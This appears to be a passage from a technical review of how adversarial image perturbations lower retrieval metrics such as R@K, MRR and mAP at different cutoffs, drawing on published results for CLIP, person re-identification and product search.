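Ordinary training also does little to build up large leads. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, studied models such as CLIP, whose training loss almost vanishes once each image is closer to its own caption than to any other, even if all the images lie in one region and all the texts in another. The researchers shifted the text embeddings towards the images in a direction that left the nearest neighbours unchanged. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but random noise added to the text embeddings changed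 fewer answers. They tested noise on embeddings rather than attacks on pixels, but the result shows that models with the same clean R@1 can differ greatly in how easily their first-place result changes.

### How far does the right answer fall?

If crowding matters, the item that takes first place should usually be one that was already near the top. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, checked this for seven image classifiers, from AlexNet to two vision transformers. They kept the 19,025 ImageNet images that all seven classified correctly. Using PGD with budgets up to 38/255 and a second attack designed to find changes with a small ℓ2 length, they created 289,244 altered images that fooled a model other than the one used to compute them. For each altered image, they checked where the fooled model had ranked the new, wrong class on the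 original image.

The correct class was first in every original ranking. The wrong class that replaced it had ranked second or third in 59.6% of cases and second to fifth in 71.1%. A wrong class picked at random from the 999 available would have ranked second to fifth 0.4% of the time.

| Group of altered images | Wrong class was in the clean top 3 | Wrong class was in the clean top 5 |
|---|---|---|
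| All | 59.6% | 71.1% |
| By type of object, lowest to highest | 47.6–70.4% | 60.1–80.3% |
| Organisms only, by model, lowest to highest | 45.6–76.0% | 55.6–86.8% |

Many of these competitors were near-duplicates of the right answer. For example, 84.6% of the altered pictures of dogs and their relatives were assigned to another class in the same family.

For a ranked list, this suggests that the right answer often slips by only a few places. The evidence is indirect, because Ozbulak and colleagues recorded the original rank of the class that took first place, but not the final rank of the right one. They also stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, when few classes had had a chance to overtake the right one, so it was probably still close to the top. An attacker who continues can push it much further down.

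A very small budget emptied the first place in an attack on person re-identification, the pedestrian-matching task of Market-1501. In *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) altered the gallery images by up to 5 brightness steps, with full access to the ResNet-50 model. The model's mAP on Market-1501 fell from 77.52% to 0.367%, which corresponds to about one correct image in every 270 places. If a query's correct images had all been at the top and each had slipped one place, its average precision would still be at least 50%.

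The correct images fell so far because the attack kept increasing their distance from the query after the first wrong image had overtaken them. The mean distance to the true matches rose from 0.80 to 1.42. The attacker also had more control than in a query attack because they could move each correct gallery image separately. The query attack by Zheng and colleagues needed 16 brightness steps to do similar damage to another ResNet-50 on the same dataset.

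The damage also depends on what the attack optimises. When Bai and colleagues attacked the identity classifier used in training, rather than the distances, mAP only fell to 52.93%, because pictures of the same person could cross a class boundary together and stay close to each other. The damage was also smaller when the attack had no access to the tested model. With gallery images altered to fool the ResNet-50, the mAP of two more elaborate models fell from 75.28% and 82.50% but stayed at or above 30.9%.

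### What the linear argument leaves out

Networks are not linear, so the gradient may change within a few brightness steps of the original image. If a score were perfectly linear, one full step along the sign of the gradient would be the best possible attack, and recomputing the gradient would gain nothing. In tests by Bai and colleagues, a one-step attack reduced mAP to 7.05%, while a multi-step attack with the same budget reduced it to 0.367%. A single step thus accounts for most of the drop, and recomputing the gradient accounts for the rest. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that predictions based on the gradient alone closely matched the damage they measured.

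*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proved that the √d advantage over random noise carries over to curved boundaries if they are flat enough near the image. It also showed that an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the best one, which is only ten times as long with 1% of the directions.

A guarantee that holds for any curvature needs a limit on how fast the embedding can move as the input changes. If an input change of ℓ2 length ε moves the embedding by at most Lε, its distance to each gallery item also changes by at most Lε. The correct item then keeps first place as long as 2Lε is smaller than its lead in ordinary distance. *RetrievalGuard* obtains such a limit by smoothing the model.

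Training can change both the lead and the steepness of the score. For a linear model with two classes, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training on the worst perturbed inputs is the same as subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from the lead on clean inputs before computing the loss. Training can lower that loss by widening the leads or shrinking the weights. In their experiments on handwritten digits, this training cut the error rate under a one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, since noise rarely points in a harmful direction.

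Kira and colleagues similarly trained a retrieval model on attacked photographs. Their loss pushes a correct image above the five nearest wrong ones, which helps keep it in first place. A second term pulls the attacked photograph's embedding toward the original model's embedding of the clean photograph, which limits how far an attack can move it.

The gain from adversarial training varies widely. For ResNet-50 on 400 × 400 pictures of food, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that it raised the change per pixel value an attack needed for 90% success almost sixfold, but it only doubled that change on the task of identifying AI generators. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for image search, though from only a handful of example queries. An adversarially trained CLIP still returned sensible nearest neighbours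 from 15,000 photographs at a budget of 4/255, while two other models did not.

Tests can also overstate how well a defence works. Bai and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 on attacked images, and its mAP on the altered gallery rose from 0.367% to 74.14%, while its mAP on clean images fell by less than one point. But they had created that gallery by attacking the model before retraining, so the result does not show how well the retrained model would withstand a new white-box attack.

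## How does the gap change from one cutoff to the next?

A very small budget often pushes the correct item out of first place but leaves it near the top of the list, so R@1 falls sharply while R@10 barely changes. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) treats attack success at R@1 alone as insufficient because the correct item may have moved down only slightly. Many attack papers score the same attack at K = 1, 5 and 10. By definition, recall under attack cannot decrease as K increases, but its gap from clean recall can widen or narrow.

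### The attacked score never falls as K grows

The critical radius never shrinks as K grows, because any change that removes the correct item from the top K + 1 also removes it from the top K:

r_K ≤ r_(K+1)

Any query that survives a budget at K therefore also survives it at K + 1, so

A_K(ε) ≤ A_(K+1)(ε) for every ε

For each query, a single change is the worst one at every cutoff. Suppose an attacker can push the correct item no lower than eighth place within the budget. The change that does this makes the query fail at K = 1 to 7, and no allowed change can make it fail at K = 8. With a perfect attack, one attacked list per query would be enough to score all the cutoffs, though real attacks may do better at the cutoff they aim for.

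*Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) estimated how far apart these radii are for image classifiers of the time. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs, pushing the right label out of the top three took changes 2.0 to 2.7 times as large, on average, as pushing it out of first place. On ImageNet, pushing it out of the top five took changes about 2.5 to 2.8 times as large. The changes aimed at the top three removed the label from the top five for only 9% of the digits and 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. The ratios are rough, because an attack only gives an upper limit on a radius. For example, a slower attack removed the label from the top five on ImageNet with changes about half as large as the paper's own method needed.

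The ordering reverses when failure means that a chosen item is promoted into the top K. The smallest change that achieves this shrinks or stays the same as K grows, because an item that reaches first place is also in the top ten. *RobustMask* (2025) uses a promotion criterion of this kind for text search, where a ranker is robust at K if no document ranked below K can enter the top K.

If robustness means that the top K items stay the same, robustness at one cutoff does not guarantee robustness at a larger or smaller one. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) show this for classifiers in *Relaxing Local Robustness*. Suppose three labels score 9, 5 and 4.8, and an attacker can move each score by up to 0.5. The top label cannot change, but the third can overtake the second, so the top-one set is safe and the top-two set is not. Researchers who measure how much of the clean top ten remains there after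 an attack therefore cannot assume that larger cutoffs are safer.

### Why the gaps can come in either order

The clean score and the attacked score can both rise with K, so the gap between them can move either way. Consider ten queries with these radii (r_1, r_5), in units of 1/255:

(0, 0), (0, 0.5), (0, 1), (0, 1), (0.5, 1), (0.5, 2), (1, 2), (1, 4), (2, 4), (4, 8)

Without an attack, the first query fails at both cutoffs, the next three have their correct item in places 2 to 5, and the other six have it in first place. At ε = 1, for example, only the last two queries have r_1 above the budget, so R@1 is 20%. Five queries have r_5 above the budget, so R@5 is 50%.

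| ε (out of 255) | R@1 | R@5 | R@5 minus R@1 | Absolute gap, K = 1 | Absolute gap, K = 5 | Relative gap, K = 1 | Relative gap, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 33% | 11% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 67% | 44% |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 83% | 67% |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 80 | 100% | 89% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 90 | 100% | 100% |

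At ε = 0.5 the absolute gap is twice as large at K = 1 as at K = 5. At ε = 1 the two gaps are equal, and from ε = 2 onwards the gap is larger at K = 5. For the same model and attack, someone who tested only at ε = 0.5 would conclude that the attack mainly hurts first place, while someone who tested only at ε = 4 would conclude that it hurts the top five more.

The distance between the two scores explains the switch. Rearranging the definition of the gap gives

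G_5(ε) − G_1(ε) = [A_5(0) − A_1(0)] − [A_5(ε) − A_1(ε)]

The absolute gap is therefore larger at K = 1 than at K = 5 exactly when the two curves are further apart than they were without an attack. The distance between them is the share of queries with r_1 ≤ ε < r_5. These queries have lost first place, or never had it, but the attacker cannot push them out of the top five. A query joins this group when ε reaches r_1 and leaves it when ε reaches r_5. At ε = 0.5, two queries join and one leaves, so the distance widens from 30 to 40 points. At ε = 1, two join and three leave, returning the distance to 30 points. If the attacker can break every query, the distance eventually falls to zero. The gap at each cutoff then equals the clean score, which is at least as high at the larger K.

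The curves for different cutoffs don't have to move apart first. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* plots the accuracy that its proofs guarantee at each ℓ2 budget. On CIFAR-10, the curves for different k moved closer together as the budget grew, so the guaranteed accuracy lost more points at larger k. On ImageNet, the curves stayed about equally far apart, so the loss was similar at every k. At a budget of 0.5, the guaranteed accuracy on ImageNet was 46.6% for the top label, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five. These are lower bounds on accuracy, so the true attacked curves could be spaced differently.

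### When the relative gap is larger at the larger cutoff

In the ten-query example, the relative gap is larger at K = 1 until the gaps at both cutoffs reach 100%. Published attack success rates are often higher at K = 1 too. In *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), one transfer attack on image-caption matching had a success rate of 57% at K = 1 and 29% at K = 10.

The definitions do not guarantee this order, and an example with two queries reverses it. Let their radii (r_1, r_5) be (4, 8) and (0, 0.5), again in units of 1/255. Without an attack, R@1 is 50% and R@5 is 100%. At ε = 1, the first query is still right at both cutoffs, but the second query's correct match has dropped out of the top five. R@1 stays at 50% and R@5 falls to 50%, so the relative gap is zero at K = 1 and 50% at K = 5.

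This can happen because R@5 includes queries that R@1 leaves out, namely those whose correct item ranked second to fifth when clean. If they are fragile enough, the relative gap is larger at K = 5. In terms of scores, the condition is

A_1(ε)/A_5(ε) > A_1(0)/A_5(0)

In words, first-place hits make up a larger share of the top-five hits after the attack than before it. In the two-query case, that share rises from 50% to 100%. In the ten-query example, it falls from 67% before the attack to 50%, 40%, 33% and 0% as the budget grows to ε = 4.

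An evaluator can avoid the problem by tracking only the queries that rank first when clean. Among those, the share that leaves the top five cannot exceed the share that loses first place. The ten-query example has six such queries. At ε = 1, four of them have lost first place, but only one has left the top five. R@5 also loses three other queries at this budget, but those never counted towards R@1.

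### How graded metrics mix the cutoffs

MRR and nDCG combine the scores at many cutoffs. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* describes a cutoff as the place where a user stops reading, and *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (2023) treats DCG, average precision and several other metrics as models of how people read down a list. For a query with one correct item, the link between reciprocal rank and R@K is exact. Since 1/K − 1/(K + 1) = 1/(K(K + 1)), adding up these terms from the item's rank onwards gives 1/rank, and averaging over the queries gives

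MRR = Σ_K R@K / (K(K + 1))

MRR is therefore the success rate across a group of readers if half look only at the first result, a sixth look at the first two, a twelfth look at the first three, and so on. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes MRR as a softer version of hits at k, the paper's name for R@K.

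MRR@10 and nDCG@10 are also weighted averages of R@1 to R@10. The weight on each cutoff is the amount the metric drops when the item falls from that rank to the next. Because the same change is the worst one at every cutoff, the gap in either metric is the same weighted average of the gaps in R@1 to R@10.

Two attacks can lower MRR@10 by the same amount but have different effects on R@1 and R@10. Suppose every query's correct item ranks first before the attack. One attack moves half of those items to second place, and another pushes a quarter of them below tenth place. Both lower MRR@10 from 1 to 0.75. The first attack lowers R@1 by 50 points and leaves R@10 unchanged, while the second lowers both by 25 points.

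Average precision also counts the correct items after the first, which R@K ignores. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, worked out how several lists would score for a query with eight correct items. They used mAP@R, a form of MAP that looks only at the first R places, where R is the number of correct items. If the clean list has all eight in the first eight places, it scores 100 on every metric, and an attack that produces one of their lists causes these losses:

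| First eight places after the attack | Loss in R@1 | Loss in R@5 | Loss in mAP@R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct except place 1 | 100 | 0 | 34.0 |
| Only place 1 correct | 0 | 0 | 87.5 |
| Only places 6 to 8 correct | 100 | 100 | 89.7 |
| Only place 5 correct | 100 | 0 | 97.5 |

R@1 counts the first list as a total loss and the second as no loss, but people preferred the first. From 3,200 choices between pairs of such lists, Chun and colleagues calculated preference scores of 70.9 for the first list, 13.2 for the second, 10.7 for the third and 4.9 for the fourth. mAP@R ranks the lists in the same order. The study compared metrics and involved no attacks, but it suggests that R@1 can be a poor measure of how much an attack matters to users when a query has many good answers.

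Whether mAP or R@1 loses the larger share of its clean score can depend on the dataset. In the sweep by Zheng and colleagues, a budget of 4/255 removed 46% of mAP and 39% of R@1 on the pedestrian pictures, but 39% of mAP and 41% of R@1 on the bird pictures.

### More correct items raise the score without more robustness

Under R@K, an attack succeeds only when no correct item is left in the top K. Suppose an attacker can bring item B to first place at ε = 1, but needs ε = 3 to bring any wrong item other than B there. If B is labelled wrong, r_1 is 1. If B is also an acceptable answer and is labelled correct, r_1 is 3, even though the model, the gallery and the attack are the same. Labelling more items as correct can raise the attacked score but never lower it.

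The number of correct captions per photograph can have a large effect on clean scores. Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri (2026), in *Whispers from the Neighbors*, used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to find captions for photographs in the COCO collection. Its R@1 was 73.44% under the standard protocol, which gives each photograph five correct captions, and 54.96% under a protocol with only one. Vo and colleagues warn that the two figures are not comparable.

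COCO's standard labels also miss many good matches. Chun and colleagues had people check the top results of five models and added the matches that these people accepted. The average caption went from one correct image to 8.5, and the average image from five correct captions to 17.9. On this set, which uses a subset of the queries, the largest CLIP model they tested scored an R@1 of 72.17%, compared with 46.44% under the original labels. In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024), human raters accepted 70.2% of the images that COCO's labels had counted as one model's retrieval errors.

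Missing labels can make an attack look more harmful than it is. If a tiny change swaps the labelled photograph for an unlabelled one that fits the caption equally well, R@1 for that query drops from 1 to 0 even though the user gets an equally good result. Such swaps are likely at small budgets because near-duplicates usually have the closest scores. Raising K only partly solves this problem. Chun and colleagues point out that a query may have more plausible matches than the usual cutoffs of 5 or 10, so unlabelled good answers could fill the whole top ten.

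Complete labels do not necessarily shrink the gap, because they raise the clean score as well as the attacked one. A query that failed on clean input under incomplete labels may now succeed with a small radius, and an attack that breaks it then adds to the gap.

### Cutoffs that are large for the gallery

The attacked score also rises when K covers much of the gallery. When K equals the number of items N, no attack can push the correct item out of the top K. With one correct item per query, a random ranking scores K/N on average. Hoyt and colleagues tested models that rank entities in databases of facts, which range in size from 14 to 40,559 entities. At K = 10, a random ranking would score about 71% on the smallest database and 0.02% on the largest.

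To make such scores comparable, they subtract the chance level and rescale the result so that a perfect ranking still scores 1:

adjusted R@K = (R@K − K/N) / (1 − K/N)

Suppose a gallery has 20 items and a model's clean scores are 60% for R@1 and 90% for R@10. An attack then scrambles the ranking completely, so R@1 falls to 5% and R@10 to 50%. The relative gaps are 92% and 44%, so the model looks much more robust at K = 10. But the adjusted scores, which were 0.58 at K = 1 and 0.80 at K = 10, both fall to zero, a relative loss of 100%. A strong demotion attack can push correct items lower than a random ranking would, which makes the adjusted score negative.

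The chance level rises further when a query has several correct items. With m correct items per query, a random ranking has at least one in the top K with probability of about 1 − (1 − K/N)^m. For the bird pictures, with about 59 correct images among almost 6,000, that is about 1% at K = 1, 10% at K = 10 and 63% at K = 100. An attacked R@100 of 63% on that dataset would be no better than chance.

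A similar problem arises when evaluators save time by ranking the correct item against a random sample of the gallery. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) describes a roughly linear mapping from each cutoff on the sample to a larger cutoff on the full gallery with the same recall. Sampled recall and full-gallery recall at the same cutoff are therefore different measures, as *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) also stresses.

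Researchers use COCO, for example, both with all 5,000 test images and in five parts of 1,000. If the 999 wrong images in a part are a random sample of the 4,999 in the full set, the highest-ranked of them is, on average, fifth among all the wrong ones. A correct image that comes first in the part would therefore typically be in the top five of the full set. Consistent with this, a comparison of 25 models by Chun and colleagues found that the models' order by R@1 on the 1,000-image parts agreed more closely with their order by R@5 on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.97) than with their order by R@1 on the full set (0.89).

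By the same reasoning, the critical radius r_1 on the small gallery should be closer to the full gallery's r_5 than to its r_1. The mismatch becomes extreme with smaller samples. Hoyt and colleagues mention a benchmark that ranks each correct answer among 1,001 candidates, although the database has about 80 million entities. If the candidates were a random sample, an attack would have to push the answer below roughly place 800,000 in the full ranking to move it out of the sampled top ten.

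## What do measurements at several cutoffs show?

With a few exceptions, partial attacks widen the differences between results at different cutoffs, and nearly complete attacks narrow them again. This pattern appears in measurements of caption search, product search, pedestrian matching and image classification.

### Attacks on caption and image search

*Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* presents the SADCA attack and tests it against four models on Flickr30K, a set of photographs with several captions each. The attacker may change every colour value in a photograph by up to 8/255 and replace one word in a caption. Two of the models, ALBEF and TCL, combine image and text in a joint network. The other two are versions of CLIP that embed image and text separately, CLIP-ViT with a vision transformer and CLIP-CNN with a convolutional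 network. When the attacker had full access to the tested model and the task was to find the right caption, the attack's success rate was 100% at K = 1, 5 and 10 on all four models.

Transfer attacks pull the cutoffs apart. These are success rates for the same task, in per cent, with an attack from 2023 called SGA for comparison:

| Attack | Computed on | Tested on | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
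| SADCA | ALBEF | TCL | 98.52 | 96.28 | 94.79 |
| SADCA | ALBEF | CLIP-CNN | 85.44 | 72.09 | 65.91 |
| SADCA | ALBEF | CLIP-ViT | 81.10 | 62.10 | 55.08 |
| SADCA | CLIP-CNN | ALBEF | 49.43 | 26.05 | 20.90 |
| SGA | ALBEF | CLIP-ViT | 36.69 | 19.83 | 12.40 |
| SGA | CLIP-CNN | ALBEF | 15.64 | 5.61 | 3.00 |

Success at K = 10 is almost as high as at K = 1 in the top row, but only a fifth as high in the bottom row.

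On this dataset, success at K = 1 predicts success at K = 10 fairly well, whichever attack and models are used. In the nine transfer tests where the success rate at K = 1 was between 53% and 56%, the rate at K = 10 was between 23% and 30%. The drop in success rate between the two cutoffs therefore seems to depend more on how strong an attack is than on how it works.

SGA succeeds against CLIP-ViT on over a third of queries at K = 1 but on only an eighth at K = 10, which illustrates the researchers' argument that R@1 alone is not enough. The argument is weaker for a system that acts only on its top result. For example, a robot that takes its position from the best-matching photograph will still get its position wrong if the right photograph ranks second.

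Larger cutoffs can also separate attacks that look about equally strong at K = 1. In transfer from ALBEF to TCL, a strengthened version of SA-AET, another existing attack, succeeded on 99.58% of queries at K = 1, about one point more than SADCA. At K = 10 it succeeded on 98.50%, almost four points more than SADCA.

The tables contain no clean scores, so we cannot calculate either gap from them. A few entries are probably misprints. For example, one transfer attack has a success rate of 4.36% at K = 1 and 15.47% at K = 5, while all the similar attacks succeed more often at K = 1 than at K = 5.

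Attacks with the same budget can differ just as much in how they spread the cutoffs. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, changed photographs by at most 2/255, with full access to a CLIP model. One version of their attack disturbs only the model's attention, which is how it weights different parts of the image. Another disturbs both the attention and the final embedding. On Flickr30K, their success rates for caption search were:

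| Attack | Budget | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and embedding | 2/255 | 99.14% | 98.55% | 97.66% |
| Attention only | 2/255 | 89.82% | 80.48% | 74.80% |
| Earlier attack, one noise pattern for all photographs | 12/255 | 91.90% | 82.87% | 78.66% |
| Attention and embedding, transferred to a convolutional CLIP | 2/255 | 6.39% | 1.80% | 0.93% |

With full access and a budget of 2/255, the success rates at K = 1 and K = 10 were 1.5 points apart for the combined attack and 15 points apart for the attention-only attack. The single noise pattern needed six times the budget to come close to the attention-only attack's results. On COCO, the attention-only attack was more successful, and its success rates at the different cutoffs were closer together, at 97.10%, 93.54% and 91.33%.

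Silva and colleagues also attacked image search, where a caption is the query. They altered every photograph in the gallery but not the captions. The combined attack again succeeded at nearly the same rate at every cutoff, with rates of 98.87%, 97.41% and 96.16% on Flickr30K. They count an attack as successful when the top K contains no correct item, which seems to include queries that already failed without an attack. They also give no clean scores.

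### Both gaps at K = 5 and K = 10

*HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does report clean scores. It attacks systems that answer questions about a photograph by looking up passages in a database and passing the top five to a language model. The attacker changes only the photograph, by up to 8/255, and has full access to the retriever. A question counts as a hit at K if at least one of the first K passages contains the answer.

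They tested two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 on 5,046 questions with 169,306 passages, one of them fine-tuned for this kind of search. They tested SigLIP and the larger CLIP ViT-H on 1,000 questions with two million pairs of images and texts. From their scores, the gaps are:

| Retriever | Clean R@5 | Clean R@10 | Attacked R@5 | Attacked R@10 | Absolute gap, K = 5 | Absolute gap, K = 10 | Relative gap, K = 5 | Relative gap, K = 10 |
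|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50.57 | 62.25 | 14.00 | 20.77 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 72% | 67% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 74.63 | 83.31 | 31.81 | 44.19 | 42.8 | 39.1 | 57% | 47% |
| SigLIP | 43.47 | 51.89 | 4.37 | 7.29 | 39.1 | 44.6 | 90% | 86% |
| CLIP ViT-H | 43.26 | 48.97 | 2.31 | 3.89 | 41.0 | 45.1 | 95% | 92% |

The absolute gap is larger at K = 10 for three of the retrievers, but not for the fine-tuned CLIP, which resisted the attack best. Its R@5 and R@10 were 8.7 points apart without an attack and 12.4 points apart under attack, so R@5 lost more. For the version without fine-tuning, the distance shrank from 11.7 to 6.8 points, so R@10 lost more. Judged by absolute gap, the fine-tuned version looks less robust than the other at K = 5 and more robust at K = 10. Its relative gap is smaller at both cutoffs.

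The relative gap is smaller at K = 10 for all four retrievers, but weaker attacks on the same models sometimes reverse this. AnyAttack removed 0.9% of R@5 and 1.9% of R@10 from CLIP ViT-L/14 without fine-tuning, and X-Transfer removed 4.8% and 5.2%. These reversals, which the definitions allow, are small. AnyAttack's losses amount to about 23 questions at K = 5 and 60 at K = 10.

Luo and colleagues also measured precision, the share of the top K passages that contain the answer. For CLIP ViT-L/14 without fine-tuning, it fell from 27.86% to 4.86% at K = 5 and from 27.48% to 4.93% at K = 10. The relative losses, 83% and 82%, are almost the same at both cutoffs. Recall looks more robust at K = 10 because ten places give more chances than five for at least one correct passage to remain in the results.

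K = 5 is the natural cutoff for this system because the language model receives five passages. Even so, answer quality fell much less than retrieval. When the attack cut R@5 by 72%, the answer score fell by 26% with BLIP-2 as the language model. With LLaVA, it fell by at most 14%, even though the attackers had also altered the photograph given to the language model.

### Where the absolute gap peaks

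Measurements at more cutoffs can show the absolute gap rising and then falling as K grows. *QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements at six cutoffs on the bird pictures of CUB-200-2011. The attacker sees only the list of images the system returns and uses up to 200 searches to refine each altered photograph. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.05 on pixels from 0 to 1, or nearly 13 brightness steps. The attack was run on 100 photographs, so one percentage point is one photograph.

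| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean R@K | 61 | 73 | 87 | 91 | 98 | 99 |
| Attacked R@K | 16 | 23 | 32 | 45 | 56 | 76 |
| Absolute gap | 45 | 50 | 55 | 46 | 42 | 23 |
| Relative gap | 74% | 68% | 63% | 51% | 43% | 23% |

The absolute gap peaks at K = 4, while the relative gap falls at every step. Between K = 1 and K = 4, the clean score rises by 26 points and the attacked score by 16, so the absolute gap widens. Beyond K = 4, the clean score has little room left to rise and gains 12 points by K = 32, while the attacked score gains 44.

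The cutoff at which the absolute gap peaks can vary between models, even with the same dataset and attack. Li and colleagues ran the same test on eight models, which combined two network designs with four training methods. The absolute gap was largest at K = 1 for one model and at K = 2 or 4 for most of the others, and one model had equal peaks at K = 2 and K = 8. The relative gap was more consistent, falling as K increased for seven of the models. For the eighth, it stayed level between K = 1 and K = 2 before falling.

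The cutoff can even make a severe attack look mild. On Stanford Online Products, a set of product photographs with about 60,000 test images, Li and colleagues attacked 250 queries at the same budget:

| | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean R@K | 72.4 | 81.6 | 90.4 | 96.0 |
| Attacked R@K | 1.6 | 6.4 | 47.2 | 83.2 |
| Absolute gap | 70.8 | 75.2 | 43.2 | 12.8 |
| Relative gap | 98% | 92% | 48% | 13% |

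Under attack, a shopper who looks at ten results would almost never find the right product, yet R@1,000 loses only 13% of its clean value. A high R@1,000 is still useful if a second model re-sorts the first thousand results before anyone sees them. Recall probably recovers at large K partly because the attack aimed only to displace the original top 16 results.

Which attack looks stronger can also depend on K. HopSkipJumpAttack, an older method, reduced R@10 on the product photographs to zero but left R@100 at 63.2%. QAIR left a few correct products in the top ten but reduced R@100 to 47.2%. The budgets weren't equal, because HopSkipJumpAttack usually needed changes much larger than 0.05. Still, the results show that an attack can remove every correct product from the top ten without pushing them very far down the ranking.

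For a third dataset, the paper gives the same model's clean R@1 on clothing as 64.2% in one table and 85.3% in another. The attacked score is 0.8% in both, so the absolute gap at K = 1 is either 63.4 or 84.5 points, but the relative gap is 99% in both cases.

### The top hundred among two million images

Raising K may recover very little when a query has one near-identical match. *ARIA*, a study of tracing online pictures to their originals, also compares R@1 with R@100 in a database with two million extra images. The figures below are for queries with ordinary distortions, such as noise or rotation, plus a white-box attack of up to 8/255.

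| Model | Clean R@1 | Clean R@100 | Attacked R@1 | Attacked R@100 | Relative gap, K = 1 | Relative gap, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tracing model, undefended | 74.1 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| New tracing model, undefended | 97.8 | 98.8 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 99% | 87% |
| Image classifier, adversarially trained | 39.4 | 53.0 | 10.2 | 20.8 | 74% | 61% |
| New tracing model, adversarially trained | 96.4 | 97.3 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 14% | 12% |

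Under attack, the earlier tracing model failed to place the right image in the top 100 for essentially every query, so its attacked score was near zero at both K = 1 and K = 100. Its absolute gap is still larger at K = 100 (93.7 points) than at K = 1 (74.1 points) because its clean score is higher at K = 100.

The adversarially trained tracing model is a partial exception to the usual pattern. The attack succeeded on only some of its queries, yet R@1 and R@100 stayed within three percentage points of each other. Under attack, 17.0% of queries had no correct image in first place and 14.3% had none in the first hundred, so when the correct image was not first, it was usually outside the first hundred.

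This may be because the attack, like the pedestrian attack by Bai and colleagues, keeps increasing the distance to the correct image after that image has lost first place. It may also be because few correct images start out in places 2 to 100, since the clean scores at K = 1 and K = 100 are less than a point apart.

Other queries used pictures that people had retouched, without the added distortions. On these, the adversarially trained classifier's attacked score rose from 31.2% at K = 1 to 56.1% at K = 100. Its clean scores were 86.3% and 95.0%, so the absolute gap narrowed from 55.1 points to 38.9. The tracing model with adversarial training had much smaller gaps on the same pictures, 6.5 points at K = 1 and 4.0 at K = 100.

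### Varying the budget and the cutoff together

Only two of these studies, older ones from 2016 and 2020, give numerical results for several budgets (ε) at several cutoffs (K). SADCA uses one budget for all its cutoffs, and Silva and colleagues use one budget for each attack they test. *ARIA* varies ε only for R@1. Luo and colleagues plot several retrieval metrics against ε and find that all of them fall as ε grows, but they give numbers only for ε = 8/255. The *QAIR* study also plots R@K at several budgets but tabulates only one.

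The later one is by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*. They trained a network to generate the noise, with full access to AlignedReID, a pedestrian-matching model that compares people part by part. On Market-1501, they measured:

| ε (out of 255) | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 | Absolute gap, K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | Relative gap, K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
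|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 24.4 | 38.5 | 46.6 | 67.4 | 58.5 | 51.5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 52.5% |
| 16 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 90.4 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 98.5% | 96.2% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 91.7 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 40 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 91.8 | 96.8 | 97.5 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

At ε = 10, the absolute gap is 16 points larger at K = 1 than at K = 10, but from ε = 16 onwards it is smallest at K = 1. R@1 and R@10 are 6.3 points apart without an attack, 22.2 apart at ε = 10, 4.0 at ε = 16 and less than 1 at ε = 20. The curves move apart and then together, as in the ten-query example. The smallest attack budget in the table, ε = 10, already removes almost three quarters of the clean R@1, so the table leaves out the smaller budgets at which most queries lose first place.

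The same reversal can occur at a fixed budget if the attack changes in strength. At ε = 16, ordinary PGD reduced AlignedReID to 10.2%, 15.8% and 19.1% at K = 1, 5 and 10. The absolute gaps are 81.6, 81.2 and 79.0 points, so K = 1 has the largest gap under PGD but the smallest under the stronger attack. A claim that a model "loses more at K = 10 than at K = 1" is therefore incomplete without the budget and the attack.

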